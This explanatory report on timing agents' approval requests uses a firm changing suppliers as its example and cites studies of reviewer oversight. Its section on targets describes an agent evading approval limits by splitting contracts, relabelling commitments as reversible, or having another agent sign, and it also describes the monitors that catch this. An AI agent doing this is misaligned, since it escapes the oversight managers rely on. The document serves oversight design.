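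Actual refusals are a biased sample, because managers rarely refuse when refusing is expensive. Suppose that on day 15 going back costs 8,000 euros in half of all cases and 25,000 in the other half, and managers know which applies. If a move would lose 10,000 euros, they refuse only when going back costs 8,000. The follow-up then shows an average cost of 8,000 euros, although the true average is 16,500, so a correct estimate would look about twice as high as it should be. To correct for this, the firm can also get quotes for undoing a random sample of the plans that managers approved.

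### Asking early or late at random

Rehearsals and follow-ups test the predicted cost, but not whether the cost changes what reviewers do. A firm can test that by randomly choosing, across comparable plans, whether the agent asks early or late, and then comparing how often reviewers refuse.

Suppose reviewers refuse 20% of early requests, and the firm wants to be able to detect a fall to 5%. The number of requests needed in each group is

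n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.05, and p̄ is their average, 0.125. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is (0.917 + 0.383)² / 0.0225, or about 75 requests in each group. The firm would expect about 15 refusals in the early group and four in the late one.

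Smaller effects take far more requests to detect, about 900 in each group for a fall from 20% to 15%. The firm also needs more requests if it assigns reviewers, rather than individual requests, to groups. With ten requests per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1 between one reviewer's answers, the number needed rises from 75 to about 143. A firm that changes its record supplier once in ten years will never have that many requests, so the test suits routine plans such as software subscriptions, or a vendor that can pool results from many customers.

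The firm should count every plan from the moment it assigns the plan to a group. If agents in the late group drop some bad plans before asking a reviewer, the number of refusals falls for a harmless reason.

### Separating foreclosure from better information

A fall in refusals doesn't prove foreclosure, because managers who are asked later may be better informed. Suppose the move to B has a 0.7 probability of being bad. Managers asked before the trial always refuse, since the move loses money on average. Managers asked after the trial refuse 70% of the time, a drop of 30 percentage points, even though refusing still carries no penalty.

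Information can also hide foreclosure completely. The table again uses a 0.4 probability that the move is bad, and shows how often a manager who decides only on expected cost would refuse.

| | Without the trial result | With the trial result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any commitment | 0% | 40% |
| Day 15 after notice | 0% | 0% |

A firm that compared requests before the trial with requests on day 15 would find no difference, although the manager has lost all ability to refuse effectively. The useful comparison is between the two groups in the right-hand column. Both get the trial result, but in one the agent has already signed with B and given notice.

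Making commitments just to study them would be hard to justify. If the firm's agents already ask late, the firm can instead have them make a random half of the requests earlier, just after the trial. It could also add a group of late requests for which head office pays the cost of going back. If refusals in that group return to 40%, the cost was keeping reviewers from refusing. If they don't, the reviewers may be giving weight to past effort, though the sunk-cost experiments had mixed results on that effect.

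The closest published experiment, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), measured time rather than refusals. In it, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants checked the work either at intermediate points or only at the end. A model set the intermediate points by comparing the time each check takes with the expected time to find an error and redo the later steps. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Because the agents could redo every mistaken step, no participant lost the ability to refuse.

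### What reviewers miss

Reviewers often approve actions they should refuse, even when refusing has no downside. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who reviewed each action individually allowed 40.3% of those seven. When a model handled routine actions first, people allowed 46.1%.

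A third group set standing rules in advance and allowed 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants set 81.4% of the rules to "ask", so the rules settled little in advance. Overall, this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. Assignment wasn't fully random, because Yan put all later recruits in the third group. But every group allowed overreach at a high rate, so a firm that sees few refusals can't assume that cost is the reason.

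Reviewers' confidence doesn't reveal the problem either. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people agent-written code that sometimes contained a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 people try a new display of an agent's work. They found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

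Involving a manager earlier also has drawbacks, because a manager who gets the request in good time may still make a good plan worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with agents on six everyday tasks, and about half could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. Editing raised the worst plan's quality from 2.0 to about 2.4 out of 5, but lowered the three perfect plans to between 4.3 and 4.8.

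A firm can test its reviewers by planting proposals it knows are bad. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends doing this with software that blocks the test action before it takes effect. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. Planted errors may not keep people alert for long, though. Dissanayake's participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect.

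### Who makes the estimate

An agent may underestimate how hard its steps would be to undo, even though it knows most about them, because models judge their own work too kindly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions either in a new conversation or in the one where they had produced them. In a coding test, a model rated a working piece of code above a broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when it rated the code in the same response that produced it. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions in the conversation where it had produced the code as in a new one.

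Telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect. The bias came mainly from the code's position in the model's own side of the conversation, so the same model may give a better estimate in a new conversation. Asking about a generic agent instead of the model itself may also help. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' predictions of harmful behaviour were 0.09 to 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent, and that the generic question predicted their real behaviour at least as well.

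An agent can have an accurate estimate and still fail to act on it. In *SEAM* (2026), a DeepSeek model always received the page with the decisive fact before it reached a harmful confirmation, but it still confirmed in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that when a model should have asked first, it was 10.8 to 24.8 percentage points less accurate if permission was missing than if it was present. Software outside the agent should therefore enforce the pause.

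### When the score becomes a target

Suppose the firm requires approval for any step that adds more than 5,000 euros to the cost of refusing, and its agents earn reward for finishing with few interruptions. An agent can sign two contracts that cost 3,000 euros each to leave instead of one that costs 6,000. It can label the notice to A "reversible", which is true for 14 days. It can also ask a purchasing agent to sign, so that the commitment appears in that agent's log. Training that rewards uninterrupted work will favour whatever avoids the approval requests, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

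A cumulative limit, counted from the manager's last real consent, catches the split contract. But once the total is near the limit, even a step that costs 20 euros to undo can push it over.

To catch relabelling and delegation, the firm needs a record that the agent can't edit. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and ignores its description of them. Any file the agent creates inherits the history of every file that went into it. A firm could treat commitments the same way and count a contract signed by the purchasing agent against the plan that led to the request.

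The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, one agent caused an unsafe effect in 5.0% of attempts, down from 43.3%. The monitor reports "unknown" separately from "violation". The strict setting blocks both, so it can stop harmless work when the record has gaps. Software like this can record that the agent gave notice, but somebody still has to enter the 14-day deadline from the contract.

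A separate assessor can test the estimate, as long as it gains nothing if the plan goes ahead. The firm has to pay for a second reading of the log and contracts, and the plan has to wait until that is finished. If the assessor is another copy of the agent's model, it may misread the same clauses the agent did.

### Setting the limit

Any limit leads to two kinds of error, asking needlessly and asking too late. Wang and colleagues separate the price of a question into the interruption, the person's time to answer, and the delay. For a routine plan, suppose these come to 10, 30 and 60 euros, so that a needless request costs 100. Suppose asking too late costs 2,000 euros on average. If q is the probability that the next planned request will come too late, the agent should ask now when

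q × 2,000 > (1 − q) × 100

which means when q is above 100 / 2,100, or about 4.8%. A necessary request adds no cost here, because the firm would have had to make it anyway.

Few firms will know q, but they can use past plans to test different limits on how much the agent may add to the cost of refusing before it has to ask. The table uses invented results for 100 plans.

| Limit (euros) | Needless requests | Late requests | Total cost if a late request costs 2,000 (euros) | Total cost if a late request costs 5,000 (euros) |
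|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 500 | 50 | 1 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 5 | 10,800 | 25,800 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 12 | 24,200 | 60,200 |

The best limit is 2,000 euros if a late request costs 2,000, but 0 if it costs 5,000. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found a similar tendency to favour constant asking. With a penalty of 1 for a needless question and 5 or 50 for a missed danger, asking about almost all of 125 mostly difficult actions gave the lowest total penalty.

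That result assumes a reviewer who never tires. Turan also simulated one who is fully reliable for 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. Asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about 64% of actions let 42% through. These figures depend on an assumed rate of tiring, which nobody has measured in people who approve agents' actions. Still, even a small effect could change the firm's choice. If 90 needless requests lead the manager to approve one bad plan at a cost of 5,000 euros, the total for a limit of 0 rises to 14,000 and a limit of 500 becomes better.

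Some losses don't belong in this calculation. If nobody can put a value on the history at A, the agent should ask before deleting it, however much of the limit is left.

### What to tell the reviewer

A request for approval should state what refusing costs today, what it would have cost at the start, what the firm can't restore, and when the position will next get worse. On day 10 after notice, the manager might read this:

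| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does refusing cost today? | 6,500 euros: 6,000 to leave B and 500 to correct the announcement |
| What would it have cost at the start? | Nothing |
| What can't the firm restore? | A now knows that the firm planned to leave. All records are intact |
| When is the next deadline? | Day 14. After that, refusing costs about 16,500 euros and needs A's agreement |

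Only today's cost should affect whether the manager refuses. Comparing it with the cost at the start shows how much of today's cost the agent caused, which matters when the firm decides how early the agent should ask next time. The request should also list the undo steps, as *POLAR* does before an action runs, and mark any price that is a guess.

How the request presents the facts may also matter. Hossain and colleagues had 80 people make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which would break a restriction the user had set. Each person saw one of four displays.

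| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect of the steps stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

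Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect probably helped too. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as the manager's trouble with A and B does, reviewers with either of the last two displays approved seven of 30 unsafe requests.

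None of the four displays included the cost of refusing. Showing it could backfire, because a manager who reads that refusing costs 6,500 euros may approve a bad plan without working out that going ahead would lose more. A firm can test whether this happens by adding the four answers to a random half of the late requests in its own timing experiment.
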